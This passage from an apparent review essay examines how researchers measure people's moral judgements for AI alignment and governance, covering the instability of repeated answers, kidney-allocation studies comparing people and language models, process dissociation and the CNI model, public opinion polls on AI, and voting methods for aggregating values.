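The two sessions therefore disagree on 18% of cases and agree on 82%, including the 1% in which she departs from her preference both times. A model that had learned her preferences perfectly would still predict only 90% of her answers in either session. If a developer reported 88% accuracy, the model would have almost no room to improve. Without a second session, nobody could distinguish this model from a mediocre model of a doctor whose answers never change.

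Repeating the questions would solve the problem in this example. If the doctor answered each one five times, her majority answer would go against her preference in fewer than 1% of cases.

The same 10% can also arise if she is completely firm about four cases in five and might as well toss a coin about the fifth. She would change her answer on only 10% of cases between sessions, and the limit on prediction would still be 90%. But taking the majority of five answers, or of fifty, would not reveal a preference about the coin-toss cases, because she has none. Boerstler and colleagues' results look more like this second pattern, since participants were almost perfectly stable on easy comparisons and much less stable on close ones.

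This is a problem for anyone modelling a person's values, because close cases reveal the most about how she weighs one consideration against another. Some developers use active learning, in which an algorithm picks the questions likely to be most informative, and these will often be close cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the technique's value depends on how much people's preferences and responses vary, which developers need to estimate beforehand.

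### Listening to people decide

In a think-aloud interview, participants say what they are thinking while they make a judgement. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with 20 people in the United States. Interviewers first asked which features of a patient should count. Participants then made three choices between patients, explaining their reasoning as they went. Boerstler and colleagues' participants had often changed their minds on two of these comparisons, which also divided the new group, by 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

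Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighting of features would miss. One thought it mattered whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise alike. A model with a fixed weight for each feature cannot represent either rule, so it may make a consistent person look erratic.

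Four other participants, out of 20, did revise an opinion about which features matter while discussing it. One first said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

Interviews can reveal such reasons, but they can't establish that those reasons produced the choice. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on considerations they never mentioned. The interviewers also showed participants five decision strategies, ranging from following one's gut to adding up weighted features. Many chose the weighted strategy but could only rank the features, not assign them numbers. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

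The interview may also change the judgement, as Haidt feared. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that effect in moral dilemmas. Researchers who use think-aloud interviews should therefore have a second group make the same choices in silence. If the two groups choose differently, the interviews do not show how people judge when they aren't asked to explain.

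### Why an answer changed

A changed answer can be noise, learning, a response to context, or a sign that the person has no settled view. The stability score does not distinguish between these possibilities. Each of the four invented participants below chose Patient A seven times and Patient B three times, so each has a stability score of 70%.

| Explanation | Answers in ten sessions | How to check |
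|---|---|---|
| Noise around a settled preference | A B A A A B A A B A | Show her the conflicting answers and see whether she calls one a mistake |
| Learning | B B B A A A A A A A | See whether she keeps the later answer and can say what changed her mind |
| Context | A A B A B A A A B A | Vary the suspected cause at random and see whether the answer follows it |
| No settled view | B A A B A A B A A A | Offer an "undecided" answer, and ask how confident she is |

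Learning is the easiest to recognise because the change goes in one direction and then lasts. If people learn, their answers in the last two sessions should agree with each other more than their answers in the first two do. Averaging all ten sessions would then be a mistake, because it would mix a view the participant has given up with the one she now holds.

The researcher has to know what differed between sessions. Perhaps the third participant chose Patient B whenever the session opened with a story about someone who had spent years on the waiting list. The researcher could assign that story to random sessions and check whether the answers change when it is included and change back when it is left out. She would still have to decide whether the story gave the participant a relevant reason to choose Patient B or merely put her in a certain mood, which is partly a moral question.

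Noise and the lack of a settled view are the hardest to tell apart. Counting ten answers is not enough, because someone who tossed a coin would choose the same patient at least seven times in about a third of such series. It helps to make one patient's outcome slightly better, for example by adding a year to the life Patient B would gain. A person who considered the two patients exactly equal should now choose B consistently. If she still wavers, she is probably torn between considerations she does not know how to compare.

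Indifference can also be part of a stable strategy. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may pick either one on different days without changing her view. They add that the patients will care which of them is chosen, so a developer needs to know when the answers were arbitrary.

### Letting people say they are undecided

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers from earlier kidney studies with those of nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. In one set of 14 comparisons, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and each model answered the whole set 60 times. People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs.

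In the comparisons from Boerstler and colleagues, the models agreed with people on the easy cases but often favoured the other patient on contested ones. They also combined features differently. In a separate set of 28 comparisons, 289 people tended to give a patient's age more weight than drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Two models always chose the younger patient, however ill that patient was or however much they drank.

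Dickerson and colleagues describe the models as more deterministic than people. This is right if one compares a model with a population, which they argue is the relevant comparison when a single system advises everyone. But it does not show that the models were more consistent than an individual person. The 17.3% mostly reflects whatever disagreement there was among people, plus any inconsistency in each person's own answers. When Boerstler and colleagues asked participants the same question repeatedly, participants went against their own usual choice about 1% of the time on easy comparisons and 10% to 14% of the time on contested ones.

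The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most of the comparisons, while the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made some difference to a few models, but none became as undecided as people.

Further training helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when a coin flip was not an option, and from 45% to 66% when it was. The models now chose the coin flip fairly often, but more than 60% of those choices were in cases where the person had not chosen it, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had. Some of these errors may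 be unavoidable. The models received a description of the patients but not of the person answering, and nobody knows how often the 132 people would have repeated their own coin flips.

The different wordings also matter for surveys of people. Someone who chooses to flip a coin may be unable to decide, or may firmly believe that patients with similar claims deserve an equal chance. Someone who answers "I need more information" is complaining about the question. A single "undecided" button would record all of these as the same answer. It would also let people avoid a hard choice they could have made with a little more effort.

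Leaving the option out also causes problems, as the dispute over the Moral Machine's forced choices showed. A researcher could give the option to a random half of participants, ask those who choose it why, and then ask which patient they lean towards. She would learn how many people are undecided without losing the information a forced choice provides.

### Taking away time or attention

Researchers can test the deliberation assumption by making deliberation harder. Under time pressure, participants have to answer within a few seconds, and researchers may compare them with others who have to wait before answering. Under cognitive load, participants do a second task at the same time, such as remembering a pattern of dots. If people need conscious reasoning to reach their judgements, time pressure and cognitive load should each affect their answers.

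Most of these experiments test dual-process theory, which links slow reasoning to utilitarian judgements. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes an early experiment by Greene and colleagues. Participants read dilemmas such as the footbridge case while digits scrolled across the screen, and had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. As the theory predicted, the extra task made participants slower to judge in favour of sacrificing someone.

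Later experiments have given the theory less support. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people under time pressure gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for 559 people who had to wait. The difference was not significant and was the opposite of what the theory predicts. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants, including some studies that tired people out beforehand or told them to think carefully. On average, encouraging reasoning made judgements more utilitarian by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not quite significant (p = .057). Small studies with contrary results seemed to be missing from the published literature, and one correction for this reduced the estimate to −0.02.

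One objection is that the methods may not have worked. Time pressure can stop people from understanding the story, and about half of the results came from studies that never checked whether the manipulation had its intended effect. Where a check confirmed that it did, the average effect was still small (0.11) and only just significant (p = .039).

The results count against the claim that reasoning pushes people towards utilitarian answers, but they provide less evidence about whether people reason at all. If thinking longer made some participants more utilitarian and others less so, the changes could cancel out in the average. A participant whose reasoning confirms her first reaction would also give the same answer as if she had not reasoned.

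A better test would ask the same people twice, first quickly and then with plenty of time, and count changes in both directions. It would also need a control group that answers twice without a time limit because, as the example of the doctor shows, 18% of answers can change between sessions even when nobody has thought any harder.

### Process dissociation

Traditional dilemmas also cannot show whether someone who approves of sacrificing one person to save five cares a great deal about saving lives or simply does not mind killing. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, separated the two with process dissociation, a method from memory research.

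The method needs two versions of each dilemma. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, give the example of a driver who can avoid hitting a fallen mother and child only by swerving into someone else. In the incongruent version, the driver would swerve into one old woman, so concern for the best outcome is a reason to swerve and reluctance to cause harm is a reason not to. In the congruent version, the driver would swerve into a group of children, so both are reasons not to swerve.

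Let U be the probability that a concern for outcomes decides the answer, and D the probability that a reluctance to harm decides it when outcomes do not. Then:

*P(reject harm in congruent dilemmas) = U + (1 − U) × D*

*P(reject harm in incongruent dilemmas) = (1 − U) × D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and D follows:

*U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)*

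*D = P(reject, incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)*

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge ten dilemmas of each kind.

| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Ben | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 0.33 |

In a traditional study, which would use only the incongruent dilemmas, Ana and Ben would count as equally utilitarian because both accept harm in seven out of ten. Ben's answers to the congruent dilemmas show that he often accepts harm even when it makes things worse.

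Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load lowered the utilitarian inclination (U) without affecting the deontological inclination (D), while encouraging empathy raised D without affecting U. This suggests that reasoning contributes to U and emotion to D, but the evidence for the load effect is weak. The load experiment had only 56 participants, and when Rehren combined 12 studies that allowed this analysis, the effect of load on U was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant (p = .079).

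It is also unclear what D measures. Ludwig and colleagues note that it can reflect an emotional aversion to harm or deliberate use of a moral rule, so a high D does not show that someone judged by intuition.

The equations also assume that concern for outcomes takes priority, and that reluctance to harm decides an answer only when concern for outcomes does not. If reluctance to harm took priority instead, D would equal the share of incongruent dilemmas in which a person rejected harm. Ana and Ben would then both have a D of 0.3 and would differ only in their concern for outcomes. The conclusion that Ben minds harm less than Ana therefore depends on an assumption that researchers cannot test with these answers.

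Unstable answers also distort the estimates. If Ana's answers departed from her usual judgement 10% of the time, her expected rejection rates would move from 80% and 30% to 74% and 34%. Her U would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, although she cared about outcomes as much as before. A group under time pressure could likewise have a lower U simply because rushed people make more mistakes.

### The CNI model

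In process dissociation, accepting harm always means acting, so a person who dislikes intervening will seem to object to harm. The CNI model separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction over action (I). *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants.

Each dilemma has four versions. In one dilemma, the participant runs a hospital where a foreign student has a contagious virus. In two versions, a drug would stop the virus from spreading, but its side effects would kill the student, who has an immune deficiency. In the other two, the student will die unless she leaves quarantine to get treatment at home, which could spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus kills vulnerable people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

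| Possible action | Danger to others | Answer based on consequences | Answer based on norms | Answer based on inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | Death | Act | Do not act | Do not act |
| Give the drug | Cramps | Do not act | Do not act | Do not act |
| Release the student | Cramps | Act | Act | Do not act |
| Release the student | Death | Do not act | Act | Do not act |

In the model, each answer follows the consequences column with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norms column with probability N. If the answer follows neither column, the person chooses inaction with probability I, so an I above 0.5 means a general preference for doing nothing. Software finds the three values that best fit the answers to all four versions.

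Measuring sensitivity to norms separately from preference for inaction can reveal differences that traditional dilemmas hide. Gawronski and Ng combined studies that asked some people whether an action was acceptable and others whether they would do it. People asked what they would do were less sensitive to norms but more inclined towards inaction. In a trolley dilemma, lower sensitivity to norms makes a sacrifice more likely and a stronger preference for inaction makes it less likely, so the two differences can cancel out.

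Gawronski and Ng warn that the three numbers describe patterns of answers, not mental processes. A high C does not mean that a person calculated costs and benefits. To learn about deliberation, a researcher has to combine the model with something that affects deliberation, such as cognitive load, and all the doubts about cognitive load then apply to that study too.

*CAN Algorithm* objects that the original set of 24 dilemmas is too small to give reliable estimates for individuals, so researchers should not correlate the scores with personality traits. A later set of 48 dilemmas helps, but it makes the survey long and repetitive. Neither the CNI model nor process dissociation suits the kidney comparisons as they stand, because participants must choose between two patients and cannot decline to act.

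In a test of the CNI scores' stability over a month, the correlation between people's first and second scores was .81 for C and .84 for N, but only .41 for I. A high correlation means that people kept roughly the same order relative to one another. It would stay high even if everyone became more sensitive to consequences by the same amount, and it does not measure how many individual answers changed. A researcher who wants to train an AI system on those answers needs to know how many changed, and can count them using data from the same two sessions.

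## Measuring moral views for AI governance

Researchers who study AI governance usually question a large number of people only once, to find out which rules the public would support or how the people who build AI would apply them. These researchers count at least five kinds of answer as evidence of moral views.

| Task | Example | What the answer records |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a principle | How important is it that a lending system is fair? | Importance, usually with no cost attached |
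| Rank values | Should developers put privacy or accuracy first? | A priority between values |
| Choose a policy | Which of these two proposals for regulating AI do you prefer? | A preference, for moral or other reasons |
| Express concern | Does AI make you feel more excited or more concerned? | A feeling or an expectation |
| Decide in a work scenario | Would you take the company's data home to finish a job? | A prediction of one's own conduct |

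Only some of these answers are judgements that something is permitted, required or wrong. The distinction matters most for opinion polls, which people often cite as evidence of what the public wants from AI.

### When concern about AI is a moral judgement

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. These answers are not moral judgements, because people can be concerned about something without thinking that anyone has done wrong. For example, a woman who fears losing her job to AI may still think her employer is entitled to use it.

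An attitude to AI is a moral judgement only if it includes a view about right and wrong. YouGov (2026) came closer to measuring moral judgement in March, when it asked about limits on the US military's use of AI tools. More Americans supported the limits than opposed them. But someone might support limits only because they think the tools are unreliable. A pollster could test for this by asking whether using the tools without limits would be wrong even if they worked well.

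People's expectations about AI also don't always predict their views on regulating it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey in which 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, but 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. According to ScienceBlog, 43% of those who expected a very positive effect wanted more regulation. A researcher who took optimism about AI as a sign of opposition to regulation would have misclassified these respondents.

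It is harder to tell whether views on the pace of AI development are moral. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The standard behind "too quickly" could be moral (companies are taking risks with other people's lives) or personal (I can't keep up). The same poll asked what the government should prioritise, and about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. That question is closer to a norm judgement, although respondents could call every goal important without having to choose between them.

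### How the answer options change a poll

Comparing the AP-NORC result with a similar Pew Research Center question gives a rough test of wording. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 27% chose "about right" in the AP-NORC poll, so the three answers account for almost everyone. In February, Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported results that included "not sure" as an answer, which 16% gave. The share who said "too quickly" was 63%, almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but only 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow.

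The polls were seven months apart, so the "not sure" option may not explain the whole difference. But the finding that a majority think AI is moving too fast seems reliable. A May YouGov poll put the figure at 71%. The share who want faster development is much less certain, because the estimates of 2% and 8% differ by a factor of four.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that all used random sampling but asked different questions. In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap varied widely. Pew included "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, which 37% chose, and found nearly six concerned people for every excited one. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and found that 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, a ratio of less than two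 to one.

The negative share was about the same in both surveys, but the positive share was 34% in the survey without a middle answer and 9% in the one that offered it. As in the dispute over self-driving cars, leaving out an answer option can change what the other answers appear to mean. Pew also asked about a feeling and Quinnipiac about a forecast, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap.

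Answers also depend on whom respondents are thinking about. When Pew Research Center asked about the next 20 years, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative impact on society, but only 31% expected a negative impact on themselves. A governance researcher who wants people's views on what is good for everyone should say so in the question.

### Rating values and choosing between them

Surveys about ethical principles measure more directly what people value. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks, such as labelling data for AI systems) and 175 people who work on AI. After removing anyone who had failed more than one attention check, they analysed 516, 607 and 140 responses from these groups, respectively.

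Participants first chose the five most important of twelve values. They then rated values in particular situations, such as a bank's AI system automatically rejecting thousands of loan applications. Finally, they read that two values conflicted and said which one the developers should put first. An example of a conflict is that treating all applicants equally might make the system's predictions less accurate.

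In the census-matched group, 76% chose safety as one of their five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also gave most values lower ratings.

When values conflicted, the groups were more alike. All three put privacy ahead of performance, and safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness. But once Jakesch and colleagues controlled for politics, gender and other characteristics, practitioners did not differ significantly from the public on any of the five conflicts. With only 140 practitioners, the survey could have missed a modest difference. Controlling for politics can also hide a real difference, because 52% of practitioners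 were liberal, compared with 26% of the public. A company that consults only its own staff will hear from that more liberal group.

The evidence that practitioners have different priorities is therefore stronger for their ratings and lists than for their trade-offs. Recruitment is another reason for caution, since 156 of the 175 practitioners answered an open call on Twitter.

The wording of the items affects what the ratings mean. "How important is it that the system performs well?" is about quality, so someone could answer "extremely" without making a moral judgement. The explanation of safety mentioned reliability as well as harm, so safety may have been popular partly because people want products that work. The conflict questions are closer to norm judgements because participants had to say what developers should do. In their answers, participants tended to put fairness first at the bank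 and in advertising, but performance first in a medical clinic and a film-streaming service.

Later researchers have compared AI models against these results. According to *Are We Aligned?* (2025), language models mostly rated the values as more important than either the public or practitioners did, and their priorities were closer to those of practitioners. Models that agreed more with practitioners tended to agree less with the public (correlation of −0.54). A developer who asked a model what the public values could therefore get an answer closer to practitioners' views than to the public's.

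### What rankings add

People can approve of every principle on a list. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss survey about an eleven-article charter for the behaviour of AI chatbots. For the article on an AI system's identity and limits, 66% of respondents chose the strongest of five levels of support and nobody chose the weakest. Priorities were clearer when the researchers asked people to rank the articles. Knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin, while collective decision-making, sustainability and resolving value conflicts ranked low. Ranking forces people to put something last, but it does not show whether they think the last item is unimportant or only slightly less important than the rest.

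Ratings of single principles can also miss preferences that people express about a whole list. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants compared two "constitutions", or lists of principles for an AI system, produced by different methods. Factual accuracy was an important reason why they preferred one list to the other. Yet when participants rated the principles one at a time, factual accuracy came tenth out of 20, and the two lists differed significantly on only one of seven criteria. People may take accuracy for granted until they see a list that neglects it.

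Averaging several ratings into one score can also hide differences between respondents. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) measured students' ethical concerns with three statements for each of six principles. Two of the three statements about learning concerned the risks of not using AI, and the third concerned the risks of using it. A student who worries only about the risks of not using AI could therefore get a similar middling score to one who worries only about the risks of using it. The researchers also asked students to compare the six principles in pairs, which takes 15 questions. Comparing the twelve values in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues this way would take 66.

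Small changes in a principle's wording can also matter. *C3AI* (2025) tested how well principles predicted which chatbot responses people preferred. The odds that a principle matched people's preferences were 27% higher when it was worded positively rather than negatively, and principles about actions ("Provide a reliable response") did slightly better than principles about traits ("Be a reliable assistant"). Researchers who compare support for two principles should therefore use the same form for both.

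### Choosing between policies

Conjoint experiments make people weigh several considerations at once. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

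Safety had the largest effect, with a 12-point advantage over innovation. People also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but those differences were only about a quarter as large. A 12-point gap means that people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%. However, both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, where safety could neither win nor lose. If *x* is the share of the remaining pairs in which people chose safety, then:

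*0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × x = 0.56*

This makes *x* about 0.6, so safety won roughly three times in five when the aims differed, a clear but not overwhelming preference. The same calculation shows governments winning about 53% of the time against firms.

Countries also differed in ways the averages don't show. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = .072) and respondents preferred national rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms.

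Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, which the choices alone could not show. People who chose a safety proposal therefore did not necessarily reject the alternative.

Lundgren and Tallberg gave respondents a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks before each set of choices. But the safety option mentioned protecting people "against AI harms", while the innovation option named no benefit to anyone. Respondents might have chosen the innovation option more often if it had offered "new medical treatments from AI". The study also used quota samples from online panels, which match the population on age, gender and education but are not random.

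Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policies, particularly in the United States, do not match what citizens want. Their data support this as a claim about which short policy descriptions people prefer. The data do not show whether people think it would be wrong to put innovation first, which researchers would have to ask about separately.

In a related experiment, reported in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed on eleven ethical principles. On average, people favoured privacy, fairness and transparency, but this average did not describe many participants. When the researchers grouped participants by their patterns of choice, the largest group, 47% of the sample, cared only about responsibility.

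Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members would leave ethics to regulators, but the participants' choices don't establish this. People who want someone to be accountable when a system causes harm may have a considered moral view, and people who answered carelessly would also show few preferences. Asking participants to explain a few of their choices would help to distinguish considered views from careless answers.

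### Giving people time to think

Most respondents to these surveys have had little time to consider AI policy. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes deliberative polling, in which researchers survey a random sample of citizens before and after the participants read balanced materials, discuss the issue in small groups, and question experts with opposing views. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

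Participants in a 2017 South Korean poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) show that, among participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study, and 59.2% after a three-day session. These percentages leave out anyone who chose neither side, so they can stay level even if many undecided people make up their minds. Researchers should publish the number of undecided people at each stage and how many participants changed sides in each direction.

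The researchers also tested whether language models could replace the participants. They gave simulated citizens the records of real survey respondents and put them in 83 groups of six. At the start, support for resuming the project ranged from 28.7% to 69.5% across four simulated panels. After three rounds of ordinary debate, it ranged from 30.6% to 49.1%, so all four panels opposed the project, which the real panel had supported. A variant of the debate came closer, with support ranging from 43.2% to 53.8%. Governments therefore still need real participants to find out what citizens would think after deliberating.

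*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) measures agreement by dividing the spread of opinions (their standard deviation) after discussion by the spread before it. The spread fell by a quarter for one statement, which scored 0.75, but barely changed for another, which scored 0.95. A low score can be hard to interpret because participants may have persuaded one another with good reasons, or quieter members may have given way to confident ones.

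*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a deliberative poll shows what people would think under better conditions, not what they do think. People who prefer it to an ordinary survey assume that considered judgements deserve more weight. That assumption is reasonable for writing laws but a poor basis for predicting how voters will react to them.

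If organisers use AI to moderate a panel on AI policy, they could also lose many of the people most critical of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, found that people were less willing to take part in deliberation when told AI would be involved, and that their willingness depended on their attitudes to AI.

### Whether a code of ethics changes developers' decisions

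Public preferences affect AI systems only if someone, often a software developer, acts on them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code influences developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes it as a basis for ethical decisions.

The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just become lead developer at a company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. The code made no significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any vignette.

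Some vignettes left little room for improvement. In one, participants said whether they would download data to a personal drive so they could work at home. Among students, 27 of the 29 who saw the code and 32 of the 34 who did not said they would stay late at work instead.

A vignette based on Volkswagen's emissions scandal was a better test of the code of ethics, because many participants were willing to write the cheating software. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics said they would write it, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not. If the code of ethics strongly affected such decisions, the effect should have appeared there.

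The results do not rule out smaller effects. In the vignette about collecting users' data, 23 of the 78 people who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 37 of the 90 who did not see it. A gap of about 12 points could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but it would matter to a company if it were real. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. Participants also only predicted what they would do. The research on sacrificial dilemmas showed that such predictions can differ from both what people judge to be right and what they do.

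News stories seemed more promising. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to (p = .013). But the researchers did not control who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

The imaginary lead developer in the vignettes had no deadline and no boss, which may have made it easier to do the right thing. Later studies suggest that this left out an important part of the job. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 respondents who prioritised meeting deadlines said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who prioritised satisfying investors. These numbers are small, but interviews with AI ethics professionals in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) support the same conclusion. The professionals often managed to establish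 ethics procedures at their companies without changing the products much.

Other researchers have tried discussion instead of a document. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), small groups discussed the ethics of technology design with AI role-players, and the researchers concluded that this made participants more sensitive to ethical issues. The researchers measured awareness of issues and reasoning about consequences, but didn't test whether participants would refuse to write the cheating software.

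### Standards from above and values from below

McNamara and colleagues did not measure what developers already valued, so they could not tell whether the code of ethics had no effect because developers ignored it or because they already agreed with it. *Navigating the Nexus of ethical standards and moral values* (Hammerschmidt, 2025), a conceptual study, explains why this distinction matters. It reviews research on how people and AI systems interact, starting from a search that returned 2,090 distinct publications.

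Hammerschmidt contrasts two sources of ethical guidance. Policymakers, managers and developers set standards from above, which she associates mainly with duties and rules, and sometimes with maximising good outcomes. Individuals also bring moral values from their upbringing, culture and experience, which she associates with virtue ethics, which centres on good character. Standards give clear guidance but may not fit an unfamiliar case or another culture. Personal values adapt more easily, but they differ between people and do not guarantee good conduct. She recommends combining the two and revising the combination as AI systems and their uses change.

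The contrast corresponds only loosely to moral theories, since a developer's personal values may consist largely of strict rules, but it is still useful for designing a study. A researcher could ask developers what they would do in each vignette before showing them the code, then ask what the code requires and what they would do now. Changed answers would show the code's influence. If some developers understand the code but still disagree with what it requires, the study would also reveal a conflict between the code and their own values, which a simple comparison of averages would miss.

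Hammerschmidt's study reviews theories, so it provides no evidence of how often such conflicts occur. It also leaves open how to combine people's differing values into one standard.

### When no value wins

Suppose a regulator asks 300 people which value a bank's lending system should put first. They form three equal groups.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | Accuracy | Fairness | Privacy |
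| 100 people | Fairness | Privacy | Accuracy |
| 100 people | Privacy | Accuracy | Fairness |

Counting first choices produces a three-way tie. Comparing the values in pairs doesn't break it, because accuracy beats fairness, fairness beats privacy, and privacy beats accuracy, each by 200 to 100. The majority's preferences go round in a circle even though every person has a consistent ranking. This is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third also produces a tie, with 600 points for each value.

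The regulator could hold two votes, the first between two of the values and the second between the winner and the third value. If accuracy faces fairness first, accuracy wins and then loses to privacy. If fairness faces privacy first, fairness wins and then loses to accuracy. The value held back for the second vote always wins, so the official who sets the order decides the result.

Ratings would usually produce a winner, but possibly for a bad reason. Suppose the first two groups give their first, second and third values 7, 5 and 3 points, while the third group uses the whole scale and gives 7, 4 and 1. Privacy then averages 5.0, accuracy 4.7 and fairness 4.3. Privacy wins because of how one group uses the scale, although nobody's ranking has changed.

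Such circles may not be common. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, majorities put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness, so those three values did not form a circle. Researchers should still check for a circle before reporting a winner, and for that they need data on each pair, not just average ratings.

### Voting with models of voters

Real decisions involve far more options than three, and nobody can hold a vote each time an AI system has to act. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a solution in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which they tested on Moral Machine data from 1.3 million people. Their method has four steps:

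1. People choose between pairs of options.
2. A statistical model learns from each person's choices how much weight that person gives to each feature, such as the number of people at risk.
3. The system averages everyone's weights to produce one summary model.
4. When the system faces a new decision, it uses the summary model to predict how the voters would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to choose one.

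The averaging in the third step makes the system fast and avoids circular rankings, because the summary model gives every option a single score. But it does not remove the disagreement. If the three groups in the lending example had equally strong views, their average weights would be equal and the system would have no basis for choosing between the values. The method also assumes the same amount of randomness in everyone's choices, so it gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently, and people who find the choices difficult have less influence on the average. Any fault in the original questions also affects the system, including the lack of an option to treat people equally.

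*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests treating the principles as the voters. People would explain their choices between an AI system's responses by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to score responses on each principle separately, and then to combine the scores. This preserves the reasons behind people's choices, which are lost when their votes are averaged. But majority preferences can be cyclic among principles, just as they can among people. If three lending systems rank ABC on accuracy, BCA on fairness and CAB on privacy, then most principles favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

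### Whether combining views can justify a decision

Even a perfect voting method might not show that a decision is acceptable. Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways of giving AI systems moral values in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. Developers can collect moral judgements from a crowd, train a model on people's preferences between its responses, or train it to follow a written list of principles. They argue that none of these justifies a morally controversial output when reasonable people disagree.

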